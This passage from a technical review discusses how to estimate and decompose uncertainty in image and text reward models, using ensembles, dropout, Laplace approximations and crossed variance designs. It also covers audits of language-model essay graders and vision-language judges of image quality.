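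The main drawback of training several full models is the computation required. In the ten-head experiment, training one full model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, so training ten would take about three weeks. Training ten heads on the frozen network took 7 hours. As a compromise, each replica can have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights spread through the network. Adapters need far less memory than full copies and can change how the network processes a picture, but each one still needs its own pass through the network to compute a score.

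Small ensembles also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. If the margins are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from three replicas has a standard error of about 50%, compared with about 16% for 20 replicas.

### Estimates from a single model

Researchers can also try to estimate how much replicas would differ without training them. Dropout normally sets a random share of a layer's values to zero during training, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Developers usually turn it off afterwards. To estimate uncertainty, a researcher leaves it on, scores the same picture many times with different values removed, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. If dropout applies only just before the last layer, the part of the network that needs the most computation runs once and only the last step is repeated.

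The variance is easy to calculate when the last layer computes the score as Σ w_i z_i, where z_i are the picture's features and w_i are the weights. Dropout removes each feature with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p to keep the average score the same. The variance of the score is then

p / (1 − p) × Σ w_i² z_i²

The number of training pairs doesn't appear in this formula. With the same weights, raising p from 0.05 to 0.1 slightly more than doubles the variance of every score, although the model has learned just as much. The variance is large when a few features contribute heavily to the score, whether or not the picture is familiar. When two pictures are compared, both should lose the same features in each repetition, or the margin between their scores will contain extra noise.

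A Laplace approximation calculates which other weights would fit the data almost as well as the ones that training found. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well. If the loss stays nearly flat, many values are plausible. The method treats the plausible weights as a bell curve centred on the trained ones. For a linear last layer, the curve's covariance is the inverse of

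H = Σ P(1 − P)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected pictures, and P is the predicted preference. λ measures how strongly the developer expects, before training, that the weights are near zero.

With a single feature, H is a single number. Suppose λ is 1 and the model trains on 100 pairs that differ by 1 in the feature, with P equal to one half. Then H is 100 × 0.25 + 1 = 26, and the weight has a standard deviation of 1/√26, or about 0.20. This is also the uncertainty of the margin between two new pictures that differ by 1 in the feature. With 10,000 pairs, it falls to 0.02. If the feature never differs within a training pair, H is 1 and the uncertainty stays at 1.

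If the data never tested a feature, the uncertainty in its weight depends entirely on λ. RewardUQ tried values from 0.001 to 0.1, which correspond to standard deviations from about 32 down to 3 for an untested weight. The free constant appears here too, because features that depend only on the prompt are the same for both pictures and cancel in z⁺ − z⁻. The comparisons therefore provide no information about the weights of these features, which adds uncertainty to a raw score but not to a margin.

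The method needs only one trained model and a matrix with a row and a column for each feature, but it uses the network's features without checking them. If the network produces almost the same features for a cutaway drawing and an ordinary photograph of a steam engine, the method will rate the drawing about as familiar as the photograph.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a related formula to measure how unfamiliar an input is. If e is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, the uncertainty is

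U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ

The sum in M covers every response in the training data, and b depends on the data and the desired confidence. With two features, λ = 1, and 1,000 training items that all have the features (1, 0), a new item with the same features has an uncertainty of about 0.03b, while an item with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. Once M is known, computing the uncertainty for a new item takes about as many operations as M has entries. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from a bound on the error of the score, but their proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

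U isn't quite a distance from the training data because it shrinks as the numbers in e shrink, so an unusual picture whose features are all close to zero would seem familiar. M also counts individual items rather than comparisons. A thousand pairs of neon portraits would make neon look familiar, even though they provide no evidence about whether people prefer neon to natural colours. The matrix H in the Laplace method avoids this second problem because it uses the differences within pairs.

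To test U, Zhang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter text reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then trained a language model to earn high scores from the smaller reward model. Every ten steps, they compared U with the gap between the two reward models' scores. U rose with the gap on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. This is good evidence that U can detect a general drift away from familiar text, but weaker evidence that it can identify which particular responses have wrong scores, because the gap and the unfamiliarity might both grow simply as training goes on.

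### How the methods compare on text

*RewardUQ* tests four methods under the same conditions: 20 small scoring networks on a frozen language model, 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 repetitions, and a Laplace approximation for a linear head. The language models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the researchers ran the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion. They trained on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for text reward models.

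Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, from which the researchers form an interval r ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. They call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones:

RS = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions among them.

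The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the 20 small networks when the training data were the 62,000 comparisons of UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect. The Laplace method and the small networks did much better on language models that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. On general language models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also involve training the language model itself.

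The methods differed less in calibration on two representative models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. On average, the predicted preferences were within 10 percentage points of the observed shares, and the observed shares fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 1 point. Across all the models, the average error was typically below 10 points for the predicted preferences and below 4 points for the bounds, but the error in the bounds rose sharply for the small networks on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

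A method can pass the test of bounds by making its intervals very wide, since an interval from 0% to 100% is never wrong. The ranking score can favour a model that expresses no uncertainty. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 pairs right and be confident about 40 of those 80, but about only 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. If the same model were confident about all 100 pairs, its score would rise to 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40, even though it would flag none of its 20 mistakes instead of 16. The researchers partly guarded against this by limiting calibration error when they chose settings.

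The ranking of methods may not hold for images, but the starting model is probably still important, because a head can only use information in the network's features. An ensemble of heads for scoring images is therefore likely to work better on a network already trained on image comparisons.

### Errors that every replica makes

An ensemble reveals only errors that differ between its members. Suppose the error in replica k's margin is s + d_k, where s is the same for every replica and d_k varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The spread across replicas is then about 0.2, whatever the value of s. If s is 0.8, averaging ten replicas reduces the standard deviation of the varying part to about 0.06, but the shared error is still 0.8.

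Some shared errors follow from the design. If PickScore uses CLIP's standard crop, every replica would miss a badly drawn hand at the far left of a wide picture, and their scores might still agree almost perfectly. Similarly, each head on a frozen network must give two pictures the same score if their features are the same. Replicas also share any bias the annotators had, and resampling the data doesn't remove a bias that runs through all of it.

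The confidently wrong predictions in *RewardUQ* are evidence that text models share errors. For the 20 small networks, the intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the intervals for two responses don't overlap, the mean margin between them is more than two of its own standard deviations from zero, so at least four fifths of the networks must choose the same response. A confidently wrong prediction is therefore a mistake shared by at least 16 of the 20 networks, unless the benchmark's label is wrong. These errors persisted with larger language models, declining more slowly than confident correct predictions increased.

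Zhang and colleagues found a weaker hint of shared errors. They also measured uncertainty with an ensemble of three reward models of 3 billion parameters each, and on the summaries the spread of the models' scores didn't rise steadily with the error. Using five models didn't solve the problem, though it should have helped if the cause had been an imprecise estimate of the spread. Shared errors would explain this, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models were worse at learning the preferences.

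### Images from newer generators

A reward model is most likely to have gaps in what it has learned about pictures unlike those it trained on. *HPSv3++*, a June 2026 paper, examines this for HPSv3. One figure arranges pictures from different generators from worst to best. HPSv3's scores don't rise steadily along the row, because it scores some poor or off-topic pictures high and some good ones low. Scoring the pictures again would produce the same wrong order, with zero repeat variance.

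The researchers chose these examples to motivate a new model, also called HPSv3++, so accuracy on many pairs is better evidence. They built the HPDv3++ dataset with Qwen-Image, a recent generator whose pictures were not in HPSv3's training data. For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of six pictures, once for aesthetics and once for how well the picture followed the prompt. The table shows how often four models agree with people's choices.

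| Model | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 on its original network, Qwen2-VL | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer network, Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| The Qwen3-VL version after training on HPDv3++ | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Full HPSv3++ | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The two versions of HPSv3 come close to a replica test for images. Their accuracy differs by less than a point on HPDv3, which contains the kinds of pictures they trained on, but by 6 to 7 points on pictures from Qwen-Image. So two models can fit familiar comparisons about equally well and still rank unfamiliar pictures differently. They aren't true replicas because they start from different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

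Training the Qwen3-VL version on about 191,000 new comparisons raised its accuracy on Qwen-Image pictures by 7.5 points for judging aesthetics and 12.4 points for judging how well the pictures followed the prompt. Because more data removed these errors, at least this part of the model's error was epistemic. Accuracy on HPDv3 fell by only 1.1 points, partly because the researchers adjusted each update to avoid undoing what the model had already learned.

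The full HPSv3++ model also trains on unlabelled pictures from several generators and includes a component that estimates how capable a picture's generator is. This could explain part of its 10-point gain on HPDv3, where recognizing the stronger generator often helps predict the preferred picture. It can't explain the gains on HPDv3++, because both pictures in each pair come from Qwen-Image.

The original HPSv3's results on HPDv3++ probably overstate its accuracy. The researchers removed a pair if HPSv3 and a vision-language judge both disagreed with the annotator, so every pair this rule removed would have counted against HPSv3. The aesthetics set shrank from 164,000 pairs to 117,000, and the prompt-following set from 145,000 to 95,000. If the rule accounts for all the removals and affected the test pairs in the same proportion, HPSv3 agreed with annotators on only about 53% of the original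 aesthetics pairs and 48% of the original prompt-following pairs, which is close to guessing. Some of the removed labels were surely mistakes, so its real accuracy probably lies between these figures and those in the table.

The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs only one model. When HPSv3 scored groups of pictures made for the same prompt, the standard deviation of the scores within a group averaged 2.79 for Qwen-Image and 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator whose pictures were in its training data. They take the narrower spread as a sign of unfamiliarity, but Qwen-Image might produce pictures of more even quality. After training on HPDv3++, the spread roughly doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image and hardly changed for Stable Diffusion, at 3.65. The original model had probably failed to detect differences that it could learn, although training on clear winners and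 losers tends to widen the score gaps for that kind of picture anyway.

Several replicas of HPSv3 could help distinguish between these explanations. If the Qwen-Image pictures for a prompt are about equally good, and the replicas have learned enough to recognize this, the replicas should all give small margins. If the replicas haven't learned to rank such pictures, their margins should vary more from one replica to the next, except where they all make the same error.

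## Dividing the total variance among its sources

A picture's score can change when the same model scores it again or when the model is retrained. If the model uses a random step when scoring, comparing single scores from several retrained replicas mixes the two effects. To separate them, each replica has to score the same pictures several times.

### The law of total variance

For one picture, let s be a score and θ the replica that computed it. The law of total variance states that

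Var(s) = E_θ[Var(s | θ)] + Var_θ(E[s | θ])

The first term is the repeat variance of a replica, averaged over the replicas. The second is the variance of the replicas' average scores. Suppose replica A gives a picture 6 or 8 equally often, while replica B gives it 8 or 10 equally often. Each replica's scores have a variance of 1. The replicas' averages, 7 and 9, also have a variance of 1. All four scores together (6, 8, 8 and 10) have a variance of 2, the sum of the two terms.

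The law of total variance holds for any way of sorting scores into groups, so the parts always add up to the total, even if they don't correspond to anything of interest.

### A crossed design

Statisticians call a study crossed when every scorer scores every item. Here, each replica scores each picture the same number of times, and each score is a sum of five parts:

s = overall mean + image effect + replica effect + image-by-replica effect + repeat noise

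The image effect is the difference between an image's average score, over all the replicas the recipe could produce, and the overall mean. The replica effect is the difference between a replica's average score, over all images, and the overall mean. The image-by-replica effect covers exceptions, such as a replica that scores images high overall but scores neon portraits low. Each effect has its own variance. The values in the example below are invented, except for the repeat component, which is about what Liu and colleagues measured for DiNa-LRM at its default noise level.

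| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.60 | 36% |
| Replica | 0.90 | 54% |
| Image-by-replica | 0.15 | 9% |
| Repeat | 0.024 | 1% |

Suppose that five replicas score 200 pictures four times each. The researcher estimates the repeat component by calculating the variance of the four scores that each replica gives each picture, then averaging over all 1,000 combinations. The researcher then averages each set of four scores and removes the picture's and the replica's overall effects. The remaining variance should be about 0.156, which is the image-by-replica component plus a quarter of the repeat component. Subtracting that quarter, 0.006, leaves 0.15 for the image-by-replica component. The variances of the picture averages and the replica averages give the other two components after similar small corrections.

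Five replicas are too few to estimate the replica component well, since its standard error would be about 70% of its value. The estimate of the image-by-replica component is much more precise because it pools evidence from all 200 images. Its standard error would be about 5% of the component's value, or more if a replica tends to make the same error on similar images.

A deterministic model such as PickScore needs only one score per replica and picture, because its repeat component is zero. If a noisy model's scores were not repeated, the researcher would see only the sum of the last two components, 0.174.

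The study also needs several pictures per prompt so that each replica's scores can be centred within the prompt. Otherwise, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would inflate the image-by-replica component. Even after centring, a replica that stretches all its scores by 20% adds to this component without changing the order of any two pictures.

### Ranking pictures and using absolute scores

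When one set of replicas scores all the pictures, the replica effects raise or lower every score equally and can't change the ranking. If R replicas score each picture n times, the reliability for ranking is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15/R + 0.024/(Rn))

When scores are compared with a fixed threshold, such as keeping every picture that scores above 7, the replica effect also counts as error and adds 0.90/R to the denominator. The last column of the table shows how often two randomly chosen pictures would rank in a different order than if their scores were averaged over all possible replicas, assuming all the effects are normally distributed.

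| Replicas | Scores per replica | Reliability, ranking | Reliability, absolute | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 8% |

Averaging ten scores from one replica takes twice as many passes as averaging one score from each of five replicas, yet it hardly improves the ranking. Averaging reduces the noise because each repeat draws new noise, but the replica's error on a given picture remains because its weights stay the same. Even with unlimited repeats, the reliability would not exceed 0.80 (0.60/0.75).

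Adding replicas has a similar limit. If every replica overrates glossy pictures, that error is part of the image effect, and the formula counts it as a real difference between images.

For a model trained only on comparisons, most of the replica component may come from the arbitrary zero point. The low absolute reliability of 0.36 would then mean that a fixed threshold makes no sense for such scores, but it wouldn't be evidence that the replicas score the pictures differently relative to one another.

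### An audit of essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) applied this design in an audit of language models that grade student essays. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. The essays were for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. A second part used 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores. The study's 110,571 requests cost about $460.

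| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The judge component corresponds to a standard deviation of 64 points. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. Yet the correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges, because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with the human scores.

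For ranking essays on one topic, these components give a reliability of 0.72 for a single score, 0.79 for ten scores from the same judge, and 0.93 for one score from each of five judges. Sunkavalli reports a higher figure, at least 0.80 with one score for nine judges and with two for the other three. But that figure comes from

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_repeat / k)

which leaves out both the judge component and the judge-by-essay component. It measures only how well a judge agrees with itself. Agreement with people was a different matter: on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other.

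Much of the repeat variance depended on the temperature setting. Sunkavalli rescored 125 essays at temperature zero and found that sampling had produced between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the judge. Rounding differences on shared hardware could explain the rest, although the audit didn't test this. The range is approximate, since it rests on three scores per essay and includes five judges that Sunkavalli added after registering the study. Changing the temperature moved no judge's average by more than 9 points, so it hardly affects the judge component.

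Correcting for each judge's strictness reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points. The correction subtracted a constant, the judge's average error estimated from 100 essays with human scores, so it couldn't correct a judge that was too strict with some essays and too lenient with others.

The same method can be applied directly to images, but the percentages found for essays can't. The twelve judges are different products, so they probably disagree more than replicas trained by one recipe would. The essay component also depends on which essays the study included, just as the image component would be large for a set of pictures from both weak and strong generators.

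The audit also found that moving from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered the average essay score by 133 points, with the same essays and instructions. If a company tracks its image generator with a hosted vision-language judge, an update to the judge could easily look like a decline in the generator. Scoring a fixed set of pictures before and after each update would show whether the judge had changed. In the audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of five version changes. Rewording the instructions also changed which judges were strictest on the English essays, though much less on the Portuguese ones, so a crossed study of image judges should include wording as another factor.

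### Adding people to the calculation

None of the four components in the crossed design measures disagreement among people, because no viewer takes part. Repeat noise comes from the scoring procedure, and the image-by-replica component estimates epistemic uncertainty. An analysis that includes people has to apply the law of total variance to a viewer's choice instead of a score.

Let Y be 1 if the viewer picks picture A and 0 otherwise. If a replica predicts a probability p, the variance of the choice is p(1 − p). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the resulting split:

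Var(Y) = E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)] + Var_θ(p_θ)

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. If one replica predicts 60% and another predicts 80%, the aleatoric part is the average of 0.24 and 0.16, or 0.20. The epistemic part is 0.01, so the total is 0.21. A more common version uses entropy instead of variance.

Both variance terms come from the model's own predictions, and the division between them depends on what the model assumes about the reward.

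### Is there noise in the reward?

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward has no aleatoric uncertainty at all, as *RewardUQ* points out, because all the variation between viewers lies in their choices.

Models such as HPSv3 instead treat the reward as a draw from a normal distribution. Under this assumption, even a model trained on unlimited data would still predict a spread for each reward.

A single pair of pictures isn't enough to choose between the two accounts, but several pairs together provide evidence, because the differences between fixed rewards have to add up. Suppose a divisive picture beats a weak one 75% of the time and loses to a strong one 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each result implies a reward difference of 1.1, so the strong picture's reward should be 2.2 higher than the weak one's, and it should win 90% of the time. If it wins 99.9% of the time, Bradley-Terry can't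 fit all three results, but a formula with extra noise for the divisive picture can.

That would still not show that the noise is in the reward, because the same predictions follow if every picture has a fixed reward and viewers choose less consistently when one of the pictures is divisive. Comparisons can show whether some pictures divide people more than others, but whether to assign the extra variance to the reward or to the choice is a convention.

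### URM's two estimates

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, assume a noisy reward and try to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their text model, URM, learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute. They use the sum of the variances as the aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they train three URMs with different seeds and take the largest gap between the models' scores.

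Lou and colleagues tested both estimates on arithmetic questions such as 233 × 6,124, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the model. The gap between the three models grew, as it should. The predicted variance also grew, but an estimate of human disagreement should have stayed small, because people hardly disagree about multiplication and the answers in all three printed examples are correct. The familiar texts used for comparison also had consistent ratings, so part of the difference may reflect how the researchers chose those texts.

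A second result shows how much the meaning of the variance depends on training. In the version above, the loss is minus the log-probability of the human rating under the predicted bell curve. This loss is lowest when the curve is about as wide as the ratings are spread out. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score from the curve and penalizing its squared distance from the rating R. The average penalty is then

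(μ − R)² + σ²

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The second term is smallest at zero, so training shrinks the spread for every input, however much the raters disagree. Lou and colleagues suggest that what is left of the spread indicates how familiar the model is with the input. The same output of the same network would thus measure aleatoric uncertainty under one loss and something closer to epistemic uncertainty under the other.

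They acknowledge that the two kinds are hard to tell apart, and argue that a high value of either is a good reason to distrust a score. That may be enough for filtering out doubtful scores.

### PURM's tests

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also give each text a bell curve of possible rewards, but their model, PURM, learns from comparisons. They don't use the variance itself as the uncertainty, because a standard deviation of 10 matters little when the average rewards are thousands apart. Instead, they measure how much two curves overlap:

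BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

BC is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for curves that barely overlap. A text's uncertainty is its average BC with many other texts.

Sun and colleagues simulated inconsistent labels by reversing a share of the training comparisons. The uncertainty rose as this share approached one half, then fell once the reversed preference became the majority. They simulated unfamiliar input by testing the model on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The average uncertainty rose from 0.031 on ordinary chat to between 0.046 and 0.065, an increase of 48% to 110%.

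The PURM paper concludes that PURM detects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But the same number rises in both tests, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A user who sees 0.06 wouldn't know whether to collect more data or accept that people disagree.

The overlap depends on the means as well as the spreads, so the tests also don't show that the predicted spreads are useful. If two curves both have a standard deviation of 0.1, moving their means from 0.5 apart to 0.1 apart raises the overlap from 0.04 to 0.88. Reversing half the labels removes any reason to score one text above another, so the means should move closer together. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same fixed spread added to every score would probably show the same rise and fall. Scores for unfamiliar texts may also lie closer together, which would raise the overlap even if the spreads stayed the same. Reporting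 the average spread separately would have settled this.

### Criticisms of the distinction

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the standard entropy-based measure.

To apply Young's construction to pictures, suppose that viewers either all prefer technical drawings with labels or all prefer them without, and that every training comparison is between portraits, which provide no information about this preference. The measure classifies all the uncertainty about drawings as epistemic, since anyone who knew the viewers' preference would have none. Comparing one labeled drawing with an unlabeled one would remove this uncertainty, but adding more portraits wouldn't reduce it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part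 that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that requires a different kind of data.

One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but notes that the definition then depends on which data count. Researchers often check an epistemic estimate by adding more of the same data and seeing whether the estimate falls, and that check would fail here. The problem seems manageable for image reward models as long as researchers state which data they would collect. For example, someone can test the claim that more comparisons of technical drawings would reduce the uncertainty.

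Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the model receives as input. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even a die roll would be predictable to someone who measured all the relevant physics.

Young also criticizes ensembles. In one case he analyses, the variance among models that fit their training data exactly is proportional to α², where α sets the size of the random starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the variance, even though the training data are the same. The image-by-replica component of 0.15 in the worked example is therefore specific to one training recipe. A different recipe might give 0.05 even if its models had learned nothing more about the images.

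*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) raises a broader objection, that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or a current model's estimate of that remainder. These can all differ. The paper proposes starting from a decision and the loss from a wrong choice, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice.

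For example, suppose the task is to show a viewer the picture they would prefer, and two equally credible replicas predict a 60% and an 80% preference for A. Choosing A will be wrong 30% of the time on average. The epistemic part of the variance is 0.01, but finding out which replica is right wouldn't reduce the expected error, because A is the better choice in both cases. If the replicas predicted 40% and 80%, finding out which was right would reduce the expected error from 40% to 30%.

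### Can the two estimates be separated in practice?

In experiments, the two estimates often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 for a group of methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A high correlation doesn't prove that a method fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since unusual pictures may also be the ones that people disagree about. A stricter test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. URM's variance failed this test because it changed when the input became unfamiliar.

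*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews further evidence that methods which separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in simulated data don't always do so in real data. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can reflect disagreement between annotators, and they can shrink as a model gets larger, even when its training data are limited. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, existing estimators can become almost useless when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial. This is a particular concern for images because two annotators may agree on only 65% of pairs.

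The best approach so far is to train the two estimates on different targets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parts of a network, one trained to predict the model's errors and the other the ambiguity of the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks. The aleatoric estimate followed annotators' disagreement, while the epistemic estimate responded more to errors and the amount of data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the two estimates also identify different predictions for correction. These results show that the distinction can be useful, but the separation comes from the extra supervision, and a reward model trained on one choice per pair has no direct measure of ambiguity to learn from.

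Another approach is to check each estimate against something outside the model. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for pictures of facial expressions, comparing the aleatoric estimate with disagreement among annotators and the epistemic estimate with a change in the type of picture. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they can calculate the true values, and compared methods under several definitions.

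Researchers could run a similar check on an image reward model using HPDv3, which has repeated judgments of each pair. They could train replicas on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons, then score pairs that none of the replicas had seen. An aleatoric estimate should match how the annotators split and change little as the training set grows. The replicas' disagreement about the margins should fall, and how fast it falls would help show whether another 100,000 comparisons of the same kind are worth buying.

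## Whether a repeatable score measures quality

A crossed study shows how much a score depends on chance, on the replica and on the wording. It can't show whether the score measures quality, because it compares scores only with other scores. Still, it is tempting to trust a score that stays the same, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A score that tracks quality gives the same picture about the same score each time.
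2. This score is about the same each time.
3. So this score tracks quality.

Even if every score that tracks quality is repeatable, a repeatable score may not track quality. The size of an image file in bytes is the same every time anyone checks it, but nobody would use it to judge a picture.

An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. PickScore would repeat its scores exactly even if it had learned nothing in training, so its repeatability is not even weak evidence that it measures quality. Consistency is more informative for a judge that samples its answers, because it shows that something in the input determines the answer. That could be the quality of the pictures, but it could also be their brightness or the order in which the judge received them.

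A useful score also has to change when quality changes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which studies cultural bias in image generators, tracked pictures through a series of edits. People's quality ratings fell by an average of 44%. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its caption, rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 after five edits.

### Why a noisy score can still be useful

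The opposite mistake is to conclude that a score that varies contains no information about quality. Call the average of a picture's score over many runs its stable part. If repeat noise is the only other source of variation and has nothing to do with quality, then

corr(score, quality) = corr(stable part, quality) × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that isn't noise between repeated scorings of the same image. The correlation on the left is a simple measure of validity.

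Suppose judge A has a reliability of 0.99, but the stable part of its scores correlates with quality at only 0.5. Judge B has a reliability of 0.6, and the stable part of its scores correlates with quality at 0.9. A single score from A correlates with quality at 0.50 and a single score from B at 0.70, so the noisier judge is already better. Averaging ten runs raises B's correlation to 0.87, while A's stays at 0.50 because A's scores have almost no noise to remove.

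Noise limits how well a single score can track quality, but averaging repeated scores raises that limit. Noise affects rankings even less when the margins between scores are large, as they mostly are for DiNa-LRM.

### Six judges and seventy photographs

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability and agreement with people on the same pictures. The researchers took ten photographs that record a wider range of brightness than an ordinary screen can show. They compressed each one into a range the screen can show with seven algorithms, called tone-mapping operators, which gave 70 pictures.

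Twenty observers in a darkroom compared pairs of pictures on a calibrated display. They chose the one with more contrast, the more colourful one and the one they preferred overall. Mehmood and colleagues used Thurstone's method to turn these choices into a score for each rendering.

Six vision-language models then compared all 210 pairs of renderings of the same scene. Each model judged each pair three times at a temperature of 1, for 3,780 requests in total. Each request required all three choices and a short reason for each.

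In the table, "change" is the variability between runs. ρ is the rank correlation between the model's average ranking of the seven algorithms and the human ranking. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Contrast: change | Contrast: ρ | Colourfulness: change | Colourfulness: ρ | Overall: change | Overall: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.90% | 0.54 | 0.95% | 0.93* | 1.27% | 0.54 to 0.64 |
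| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.54% | 0.86* | 2.86% | 0.93* | 6.35% | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.44% | 0.75 | 8.89% | 0.77* | 7.62% | 0.86* |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.67% | 0.54 | 7.30% | 0.43 | 8.25% | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.54% | 0.79* | 6.03% | 0.11 | 10.48% | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 17.78% | 0.14 | 14.92% | 0.89* | 13.02% | 0.54 to 0.64 |

The percentages seem to be the average disagreement between two of a model's three runs. InternVL's 13.02% for overall quality would then mean that one run differed from the other two on 41 of the 210 pairs, a flip rate of about 6.5%. The flip rate is about 3.8% for GPT and 0.6% for Claude.

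Claude was by far the most consistent judge of overall quality, but its correlation with people wasn't significant. GPT changed its choice six times as often and agreed with people best. Consistency didn't predict agreement with people on single attributes either. Claude was almost equally consistent about contrast and colourfulness, yet its correlation with people was 0.54 for one and 0.93 for the other. InternVL was the least consistent judge of colourfulness, but its ranking still correlated with the human ranking at 0.89. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that self-consistency isn't a reliable sign of perceptual validity.

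The models disagreed with each other much more than repeat noise would explain. When judging overall quality, Claude and Qwen disagreed least, choosing different pictures in 19% of pairs, and Grok and InternVL disagreed most, at 65%. Claude and GPT disagreed on 35% of pairs, but would have disagreed on about 4% if they had the same preferences and differed only through repeat noise. All six models were fairly repeatable, so at least some of them were consistently wrong or were judging something other than what the observers judged.

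Part of the difference may come from how the models weighted each attribute. A regression of overall preference on contrast and colourfulness showed that the observers relied more on colourfulness. Grok relied heavily on contrast and hardly at all on colourfulness. GPT also weighted contrast much more heavily than the observers did, so its good agreement with their overall ranking is a little surprising.

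The correlations are weak evidence about which model is best because each is based on only seven average positions. The approximate 95% interval is 0.3 to 0.98 for GPT's correlation of 0.86, and about −0.4 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.54. These intervals overlap so much that GPT's lead over Claude could easily be due to chance. Averages over ten scenes can also hide disagreement about individual pictures. Grok's and InternVL's rankings both correlated positively with the human ranking, even though the two models disagreed with each other more often than expected by chance.

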